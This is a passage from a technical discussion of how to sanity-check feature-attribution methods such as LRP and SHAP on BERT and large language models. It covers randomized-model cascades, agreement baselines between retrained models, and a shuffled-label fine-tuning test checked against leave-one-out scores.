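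One can run the same model on two unrelated texts of equal length and correlate their relevance maps position by position. If the trained model's maps correlate at 0.3, then a correlation of 0.3 between the trained and randomized models' maps may reflect only the positions of the tokens.

Training the same model twice gives an upper reference for agreement. Zafar and colleagues' figures of 56 to 68 percent show that this reference can be well below perfect agreement. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports that changing the initialization had only a limited effect on relevance scores, though the effect was larger for longer sentences. It used Pearson correlation, which a single dominant token can raise, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. *More Than Words* (2021) repeated both of Zafar and colleagues' comparisons with whole sentences instead of tokens. For BERT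 on IMDB with SHAP, the top quarter of sentences was identical for two equivalent models in 53 percent of cases, and the overlap between trained and untrained models was lower for sentences than for tokens in 10 of 12 cases. Scoring sentences could therefore separate the two reference levels more clearly on long texts.

Partway through the cascade, the comparison should be between two models with the same trained lower blocks and different random upper blocks. If their LRP maps correlate at 0.95, the upper blocks hardly affect the maps. The method may be flawed, or the upper blocks may hardly affect the output either. Leave-one-out scores can distinguish between these explanations because they depend only on outputs. If the two models' scores correlate at 0.3, removing a word affects the models differently, and the LRP maps don't reflect that difference. Leave-one-out is a poor standard for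 redundant words, so the comparison works best on short texts.

### Shuffled labels

The label test must be adapted for a large language model because the training text has no separate labels. The next token is the label, so shuffling the tokens would destroy the input too. One can instead fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained model on a classification task, one with true labels and the other with shuffled labels, and compare their maps for the same texts. This also avoids a second full training run.

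The second copy has to memorize its shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues' threshold of 95 percent accuracy on the shuffled training set is reasonable to keep. Reaching it probably requires fine-tuning most of the blocks, because a small classifier on a frozen encoder may not be able to memorize the labels of thousands of texts. The comparison should use texts from the training set, because we know which label each copy learned for them.

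With two balanced classes, shuffling leaves about half of the labels unchanged. The texts that keep their labels are the most informative, because both copies of the model give the same answer for different reasons. One copy uses the sentiment in the review, and the other has memorized the review. A method that highlights "great" equally in both has probably missed this difference. On the remaining texts, the two copies give opposite answers, so their maps can differ in sign even if the pattern is the same.

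As in the original label test, similar maps alone are weak evidence of a fault, especially because both copies here start with the same pretrained features. The result is easier to interpret alongside two more pairs, one fine-tuned on true labels in different random orders and the other fine-tuned on different shuffles of the labels. If the maps of a true-label copy and a shuffled-label copy agree as well as those of two true-label copies, the method has not detected what the labels changed. Leave-one-out scores can again show whether there was a change to detect.
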